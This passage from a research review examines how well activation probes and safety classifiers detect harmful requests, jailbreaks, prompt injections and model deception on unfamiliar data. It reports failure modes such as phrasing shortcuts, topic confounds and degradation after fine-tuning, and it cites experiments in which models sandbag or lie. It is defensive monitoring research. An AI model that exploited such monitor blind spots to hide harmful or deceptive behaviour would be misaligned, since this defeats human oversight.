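Directions with similarly high AUROCs also differed substantially in recall. At a 1% false-positive rate, an optimised direction caught 79.7% of harmful requests and the difference of means caught 70.6%, although their AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975.

A similar gap appeared when Llorente-Saguer ran ShieldGemma for comparison. ShieldGemma is a 9-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier, not a probe. Its AUROC was 0.94, but it caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. With that AUROC, it would have caught about 44% if the scores for harmful and harmless requests were normally distributed with equal spread, so a minority of harmless requests must have scored unusually high and raised the threshold. Recall was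 lowest, between 14.5% and 30.5%, when the harmless requests came from XSTest.

### Probes that learn phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to separate Alpaca instructions from harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but they detected between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench requests and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench requests.

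Wang and colleagues disagree with Llorente-Saguer partly because they report accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC. A badly placed threshold could account for some of the misses.

The training data probably matter as well. Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, while BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions. A probe could separate the training sources by classifying questions as harmful, and it would then classify a command to write malware as harmless.

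Wang and colleagues tested the influence of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to remove the instructional pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets.

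When asked directly whether requests were safe, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, Wang and colleagues asked the models only about ordinary benchmark requests, not the altered ones that the probes misclassified. Some of the altered requests may also read oddly, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

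Better training data can make a probe rely less on vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on all of XSTest, including the harmful prompts that share alarming words with the harmless ones. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is the harmful counterpart of the question about the Python process. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on types of prompt left out of training.

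That advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts from other sources. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models may mistakenly refuse because they sound harmful. The probes relied on more than specific words, but they still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

### Leaving out one dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the choice of test data inflates a probe's score. It combines 18 datasets, totaling about 105,000 examples, that include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material the model reads) and ordinary text.

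Standard cross-validation divides all the examples at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
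| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The losses range from 8.0 to 16.5 points. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a similar loss with 29 datasets. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs. Some of these designs combined information from every token in the request.

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain none, so a probe can predict the label in those eleven by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified an example's dataset from its final-layer activations 89% of the time. But single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap. On one dataset with equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left that dataset out of training.

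The overall AUROCs may somewhat overstate the loss because they pool scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset (Fomin merged two of the original 18). If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own test data well.

Detection rates also varied widely across datasets and models. On Llama, the probes detected 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests, although both datasets consist of direct harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a dataset of hidden instructions aimed at models that use software tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks on Llama and none on the smallest Qwen model.

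Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap, including reweighting the examples and removing features that identify datasets. None improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Some of these directions evidently also help identify attacks.

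Kramár and colleagues likewise found that no probe design generalized broadly without varied training data. Their training set includes harmless requests that resemble attacks, because defensive security work often looks like offensive work. Their methods still did not fully handle jailbreaks or attackers who adapt to the probe.

### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

A request to analyse malware and a request to deploy it share a topic but should receive different answers. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can distinguish the two requests in such pairs. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair by hand. The main test set has 70 pairs, and three others have 380 more.

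The probes used the difference in means between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench requests, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. The source AUROCs measure how well the probes separate held-out AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Source AUROC | AUROC on the pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
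|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes usually scored the harmful request above its harmless partner, but they blocked most of the harmless requests anyway. An invented example with three topics shows how both can happen:

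| Topic | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7 | 8 |
| Lock-picking | 4 | 5 |
| Medication | 1 | 2 |

In every pair, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But a threshold of 1.5, which catches all three harmful requests, also blocks two of the three harmless ones. A threshold of 7.5 blocks no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones. The AUROC is only 0.67 because a harmless request outscores a harmful one in three of the nine possible comparisons. The harmless malware request outscores the harmful requests about lock-picking and medication, and the harmless lock-picking request outscores the harmful one about medication.

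In terms of within-class variance, suppose a harmless request scores $t + e$ and its harmful partner scores $t + g + e'$. The topic contributes $t$, which both partners share and which has variance $\tau^2$ across topics. The gap $g$ is the same for every pair, and $e$ and $e'$ are independent differences in wording with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting one partner's score from the other's cancels $t$, but comparing requests from different pairs doesn't. If the scores are normal,

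$$P(\text{pair in the right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

Topic variance lowers the AUROC without affecting the order within pairs. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order is 0.829 and the AUROC is 0.701, which implies that topic accounts for about 69% of the within-class variance along the probe's direction. The same calculation gives about 46% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Both estimates are rough because they come from only 70 pairs. Schwarz's shuffling test supports the explanation for Llama, since re-pairing the requests at random within broad categories lowered the share in the right order from 0.829 to 0.712, close to the AUROC.

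A single threshold has to work for every topic at once, so it also faces the full variance. With equal spreads, the best threshold lies midway between the class means and has an average error of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right),$$

where the average gives equal weight to missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. The AUROCs imply errors of about 0.35 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 32B. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on others, the errors were 0.329 and 0.229. Moving the threshold therefore helps, but it leaves a large error because topics still spread the scores of each class.

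The training data probably cause this spread. AdvBench requests concern dangerous subjects and Alpaca requests mostly don't, so topic separates the source classes and the probe gives it weight. Within the pairs, topic no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless, but it still shifts the scores, which spreads them out within each target class. In the whale-and-chemistry example, by contrast, topic varied perpendicular to the line between the classes and did no damage.

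The original thresholds did even worse than this spread alone would imply because the harmless requests in the pairs scored high as a group. The same thresholds blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, so a low false-alarm rate on harmless prompts with alarming words evidently didn't carry over to legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

### Other ways to fit the probe

Three other types of classifier trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests made the opposite error. At their own source thresholds, they blocked 0 to 15 of the 70 harmless requests but caught only 14 to 47 of the harmful ones. Logistic regression had the highest AUROCs of the three, from 0.799 to 0.893.

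Refitting the probes on the pairs raised the AUROC to at least 0.980 on the three models Schwarz tested. But a classifier that uses only word frequencies reached 0.955 when trained on the pairs, and activations added no measurable information to it. The language models that wrote the requests may have left wording cues that both kinds of classifier could learn.

A more promising probe was trained on 3,008 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the pairs. It corrects for within-class covariance, as Fisher's direction does. On three models, it scored the harmful request above the harmless one in all 70 pairs, with AUROCs from 0.945 to 0.974. At a threshold set on separate reference requests, it caught 66 to 68 of the harmful requests and blocked 11 to 18 of the harmless ones.

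The covariance correction plausibly explains the improvement, since it should reduce the weight on topic when each training class covers many topics. But Schwarz also changed the training data, the request format and how tokens were combined, so the experiment can't isolate the correction's effect. The threshold is also still imperfect, since it blocked a far higher share of harmless requests in the pairs than among the reference requests, where it blocked 1 of 479.

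No second person labelled the pairs, although an automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels. The judge rated the two requests as similar in form in only about 72% of pairs, so some pairs still differ in phrasing.

### New datasets and new distinctions

The studies disagree less once we separate tests that use new datasets of familiar harms from tests that require a new distinction.

| Study | What is new in the test | Result |
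|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | Other collections of direct harmful requests | AUROC about 0.96 against Alpaca |
| Wang and colleagues | Other collections of direct harmful requests | 0% to 43% caught |
| Fomin | A whole dataset, sometimes with a different form of attack | AUROC 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmless content in the phrasing of harmful requests | 63% to 92% wrongly flagged |
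| Tsatsos | Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29% to 42% wrongly flagged |
| Schwarz | Harmful and harmless requests on one topic | AUROC 0.70 to 0.86 with the main probes |

A direction can transfer very well to familiar harms, but the result depends heavily on the training data and the threshold. Probes fail more consistently on tests that require a new distinction, where they flag harmless requests that share a topic, tone or phrasing with harmful ones.

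Developers can reduce such false alarms by sending the probe's uncertain cases to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either the probe or Gemini alone. This approach depends on the probe's mistakes falling among its uncertain cases. Schwarz's main probes scored most of the harmless requests above the threshold, so a developer using them would also have to send many high-scoring requests for a second check.

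With an unseen kind of deception, the deceptive class changes and the main danger is a missed lie. The new distinctions above, by contrast, mostly change the harmless class, so they are closer to the tests of deception probes on honest sarcasm and role-play. Fomin's held-out attacks are a better comparison for missed lies. Probes caught nearly every InjecAgent attack on one model and none on another, which suggests that success with an unfamiliar form on one model is weak evidence of success on a different model.

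These studies did not vary cluster tightness directly, but they show that near-perfect separation on the source data guarantees little about performance on other data. Fomin's cross-validation AUROCs differ by only 0.003 between models, while the AUROCs on left-out datasets differ by 0.091. Schwarz's Llama probe had a source AUROC of 0.998 but the worst ranking on the pairs.

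## Experiments that changed the separation between classes

No published study appears to have directly tested whether tight clusters help a deception probe generalize. Such a test would change how tightly a language model's honest and deceptive activations cluster, keep everything else the same, and then apply a frozen probe to kinds of deception missing from the probe's training data. The closest studies change a training objective, a prompt or a model's weights. Any of these changes may alter tightness, but they also alter other things, and several of the studies did not measure tightness.

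### Training for compact clusters

The closest match comes from research on hallucinations, false answers that a model may well represent as true. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to make truthful and hallucinated answers form two compact clusters.

They leave the model's weights alone and learn a single vector, which they add to every activation at one early or middle layer. This shifts both classes equally, so it changes neither the gap nor the spread at that layer. The later layers are nonlinear, however, and Park and colleagues adjust the vector until the classes separate at the final layer. There they rescale each answer's last activation to length 1, call it $r$, and compare it with a centre $\mu$ for each class. With two classes, their formula reduces to

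$$P(\text{truthful} \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,(\mu_{\text{truthful}} - \mu_{\text{hallucinated}}) \cdot r}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the probability changes. The classifier is therefore a linear probe along the line between the two centres, much like a difference of means.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Class centres alone, without the added vector | 0.522 |
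| Added vector, 32 labelled answers | 0.809 |
| Added vector, 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled answers | 0.842 |
| Ordinary classifier on unmodified activations, all answers labelled | 0.782 |

Reshaping the activations clearly helped on the source dataset, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Park and colleagues then applied the vector and centres learned from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.840 for a vector trained on TriviaQA.

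The transfer is good, but the result doesn't show that compact clusters caused it. Park and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary classifier transfers, and it might have done as well or better. They show the separation in plots but don't report a measure of within-class variance. Both datasets consist of factual questions, so switching between them is closer to changing the topic than to changing the kind of deception.

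In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) measured how tightly each class clustered. They fine-tuned MPNet, a separate text encoder, to pull texts with the same label together and push harmful and harmless texts apart. The encoder reads only the text, not the monitored model's activations, so it could not distinguish a lie from an honest denial in the same words.

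They measure separation with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, the point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the overall score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

After the first round of training, Qiu and Li tried to bring out finer structure by repeatedly dividing the harmful texts into sub-clusters and training the encoder to push these apart as well. At each stage, they compared a logistic regression detector with one that assigns a text to the class with the nearest prototype, meaning the centre of a sub-cluster.

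| Dataset and stage | Silhouette, harmful against harmless | Silhouette, harmful sub-clusters | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, first round | 0.907 | 0.221 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| WildGuardMix, five refinements | 0.469 | 0.888 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| BeaverTails, first round | 0.803 | 0.122 | 0.894 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails, five refinements | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.885 | 0.833 |

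Separating the sub-clusters made the harmful class as a whole less compact. Harun and colleagues' two-part network avoids this conflict by keeping loosely and tightly clustered activations in different parts. The silhouette score between harmful and harmless texts fell by about half, but logistic regression lost only 0.009 in AUROC on each dataset. The prototype rule lost more, as one would expect, because it relies on each class staying close to its centres.

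Those scores all come from the dataset the encoder was trained on. Qiu and Li also applied both detectors unchanged to other datasets, in 12 source-target pairs. Excluding two pairs that share some prompts, the average AUROC was 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for prototypes, compared with 0.88 to 0.99 on the source datasets. Some of the drop comes from differences in labeling, since BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer and the other datasets label requests.

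Very tight source clusters therefore did not ensure transfer. They may still have improved it, but Qiu and Li report no transfer results for the encoder before fine-tuning to compare against. Comparing transfer across the refinement stages would have been a better test. On WildGuardMix, these stages produced six versions of one encoder, with silhouettes from 0.91 down to 0.47, but Qiu and Li report transfer for only one encoder per source dataset.

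### Asking the model to classify its input

A prompt can also change how well classes separate, without training the model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after a user's request and read the model's activation at the end of the instruction. One version tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another uses the labels A and B without defining them. The system discards the instruction before the model writes its real answer, so the user sees no effect.

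David and Fomin ran a leave-one-dataset-out test with linear probes on 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary chat. They ranked each held-out dataset's attacks against a shared pool of harmless requests. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine datasets that contain attacks.

| Text added after the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
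| None | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.917 |
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.949 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that asking a model to classify the input improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. That is mostly right, although asking Llama to classify by length lowered its AUROC by 1.6 points.

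The two instructions had nearly the same AUROC on Llama, but their effects differed greatly at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of attacks without an instruction, 22% with the labels A and B, and 51% with the real labels.

On Gemma, David and Fomin also computed the difference between the mean malicious activation and the mean harmless one for each source of attacks. Without an instruction, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a request to classify, the average cosine rose to 0.90. A difference-of-means direction computed from all the other sources separated the held-out source's attacks with an AUROC of 0.74 without the request and about 0.93 with it.

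This is a change in the angle between sources. In the earlier formula for a probe's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), $\sqrt{F}\cos\theta$, the instruction clearly improved the fit, $\cos\theta$. We do not know whether it also tightened the clusters, which would raise $\sqrt{F}$, because David and Fomin did not report within-class variance and showed the separation only in a plot.

Better alignment doesn't fully explain the gains either. Any added text, even the fact about the ocean, raised the transfer of Gemma's difference-of-means direction to about 0.93, but the trained probes improved much more when that text was a request to classify. Llama's direction already transferred at 0.93 with no instruction, yet its probes gained the most.

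The result is still encouraging for deception probes because the instruction needs no examples of the unseen attack. Hollinsworth and colleagues' appended questions work in a similar way. But David and Fomin tested malicious inputs, which give the model no reason to hide the answer. A deceptive model might represent a question about its own honesty differently.

### Fine-tuning on lies

Hopkins and colleagues trained models to detect lies directly. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie of their own accord. The settings include the role-played lies, chess sandbagging, sycophancy and unfaithful explanations described earlier. In others, a model continues a conspiracy theory, denies that it can handle ASCII art, judges a message differently when told it wrote the message, or defends a lie under questioning in a long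 debate.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained each model on half of the lie types and tested it on both halves.

AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting alone, and more training did not help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Training on more types of lie together did not improve transfer either, unlike in Al Zami and colleagues' experiments with pooled probes.

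Detectors transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle text pictures worked well on deliberate chess mistakes, another form of sandbagging, in which a model claims to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

Hopkins and colleagues did not record activations, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning tightened any clusters. The AUROCs do indicate how far apart the detector's output scores were for the two classes. If these scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the SNR rose from 0.36 to 2.3 on the trained types and reached only 0.7 to 0.95 on the others. The large gain on known lies therefore carried over only weakly. We would also expect this if the clusters of known lies had become tight along features specific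 to those lies.

Another possible explanation is that a model can't tell why it chose an answer, in which case training it on "Did you lie?" can't make it report the reason. Some of the labels are also doubtful. When a second model re-examined the cases where a model judged its own messages, 46% of the labels changed.

Larger models did much better without fine-tuning. When prompted, Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. The comparison is limited because the models were mostly judging their own lies, and some transcripts contain an obvious instruction to lie. But it suggests that the information needed to recognize many of these lies is available, and that fine-tuning a smaller model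 on examples did not lead it to use that information generally.

### Detecting dishonesty or detecting the weights

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) measured both geometry and transfer. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari used LoRA to train one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers, then tested whether a probe could tell the two copies' activations apart.

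The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on four models and 0.9997 on the fifth. Zolfaghari applied them unchanged to MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as biology and physics.

| Model | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on MMLU | Lowest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.805 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 1.06 |
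| Gemma-2-9B | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.720 to 0.746 | 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.999 | 60.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.725 | 0.9997 | 0.913 | 2.58 |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation in both classes together. At each model's lowest-rank layer, it was close to one in Llama and Qwen and in the dozens in the Gemma models. Transfer was nearly perfect in both cases, so it did not require a low effective rank. A low rank also doesn't prove that the classes are tight, because a few very large coordinates could produce it. In one layer, 1% of the dimensions held 99.9% of the activations' energy.

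Zolfaghari's Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between the classes with their spread, grew with depth in all five models. It ranged from 3.2 in an early layer of Pythia to 767 in the last layers of Gemma-2-9B. By this measure the clusters were extremely tight, and they transferred to new subjects almost without loss. This seems to strongly support the view that tightness helps transfer.

But the honest and dishonest activations come from two different sets of weights. A probe could identify which copy of the model produced an activation without detecting anything about honesty. Such a probe would also transfer to MMLU, because the same two copies produced the MMLU activations.

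Zolfaghari checked whether fine-tuning alone could make models distinguishable by training two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The differences left by fine-tuning alone are therefore strong enough to produce the main result.

This fingerprint's direction was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with average cosines below 0.05. This is weak evidence for Zolfaghari's conclusion that the two signals are largely separate, because the control copies are a different pair of models from the honest and dishonest copies. Each pair can have its own fingerprint, and in thousands of dimensions two unrelated fingerprints would normally be almost perpendicular. The honesty direction could therefore consist largely of its own pair's fingerprint and still have a low cosine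 with the control pair's.

When Zolfaghari paraphrased the TruthfulQA questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on every model. If the probe had detected only the weights, AUROC should not have fallen, because paraphrasing a question doesn't change them. However, Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and may have run this test on copies trained with different settings. If so, and if the probe was trained on the original copies, a fingerprint specific to those copies would have been missing, which could also explain the drop.

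Researchers could help settle the question by applying a probe from one pair of copies to another pair trained the same way from a different random seed, or by using a single model that answers some questions honestly and others dishonestly. Until they do, the high Fisher ratios and near-lossless transfer can't count as evidence about deception. Zolfaghari also doesn't claim that the dishonest copies knew the right answers, so their wrong answers may not have been lies.

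### Frozen and refitted probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make well-separated classes less distinct. Cao and colleagues fitted harmful-intent probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were harmless (general instructions, code, mathematics problems and medical exam questions), but 84 of the versions became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests.

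Cao and colleagues read each model at two places, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the answer. They report how much of the original SNR remained after fine-tuning. The table gives medians, where 1 means no change.

| Probe | Request, refusals weakened | Template, refusals weakened | Template, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
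| Refitted on the fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, tested on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The frozen probe worked as well as before at the end of the request, even on a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, it typically lost more than half its SNR in versions with weakened refusals, and refitting the probe usually recovered only part of the loss.

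These two figures suggest that looser clusters and a change in the best direction contributed similar amounts to the loss. If the original and refitted probes are close to the best possible directions, $\sqrt{F}$ fell to about 0.67 of its original value. The frozen probe's separation fell to 0.38 of its original value, so its poorer fit accounts for a further factor of 0.38/0.67, or about 0.57. The split is approximate because the figures are medians over many models.

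The frozen probe's AUROC at the template was still at least 0.981 in every version. The clusters had started so far apart that losing most of the separation hardly affected the ranking. But at its original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found similar damage with four kinds of monitor, which detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. LoRA fine-tuning lowered a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 2%. Duan read activations at the last token of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues also found the damage.

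The two studies also agree on one exception, the XSTest dataset. Duan's most stable monitor separated the dataset's safe and unsafe prompts, and Cao and colleagues' frozen probe kept 80% of its SNR at the template there, about twice as much as on their main requests.

Retraining Duan's probes recovered most of the performance they had lost. Realigning the new activations, which requires no labels, also recovered most of it and repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it. This is useful to a developer whose model has changed, but Duan tested the repaired probes on the same kinds of input as before.

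Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks and tested probes for information unrelated to deception. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. However, Tsatsos found that probes trained on base models still worked on models distilled from stronger ones, even though the activations had rotated.

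All these experiments change the model and keep the task the same, whereas an unseen kind of deception changes the task. They matter mainly because fine-tuning is an obvious way to tighten clusters. Anyone who tries it will have to refit the probe on the source data afterwards. Otherwise, a drop in performance could come from an outdated probe direction instead of the tighter clusters.

### What a direct test would need

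Some existing experiments hold source separation nearly constant and show that other factors matter a lot. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, three of five deception probes trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new dataset, AI Liar, but none exceeded 0.706 on role-played lies. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, whereas in the role-play data the answers themselves differ.

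Natarajan and colleagues varied the training data far more widely, and the wording of the instruction pair explained most of the variation in performance. Different wordings presumably produce clusters of different tightness, but they left tightness out of their analysis. Measuring tightness for each of their probes would show whether it predicts transfer, although a correlation could still come from the wording itself.

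A controlled experiment could adapt the temperature sweep that Kornblith and colleagues used on image networks. Researchers would fine-tune several copies of one language model on the same honest and deceptive responses, changing only how strongly the training objective compresses each class. For each copy, they would refit a source probe and measure within-class variance on new source examples. They would then test the frozen probe on kinds of deception left out of both the fine-tuning and the probe's training. They would also fit another probe on those kinds to check whether the copy's representations still contained the information needed to distinguish honest from deceptive responses.

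The copies would also have to keep telling the left-out lies at similar rates, since fine-tuning on deception could change their behaviour as well as their geometry. Using the same recorded responses for every copy would avoid that problem but make the text off-policy. Running the test both ways, and repeating it with source data in several styles as Kumar did, would help separate the effect of tightness from those of authorship and format.
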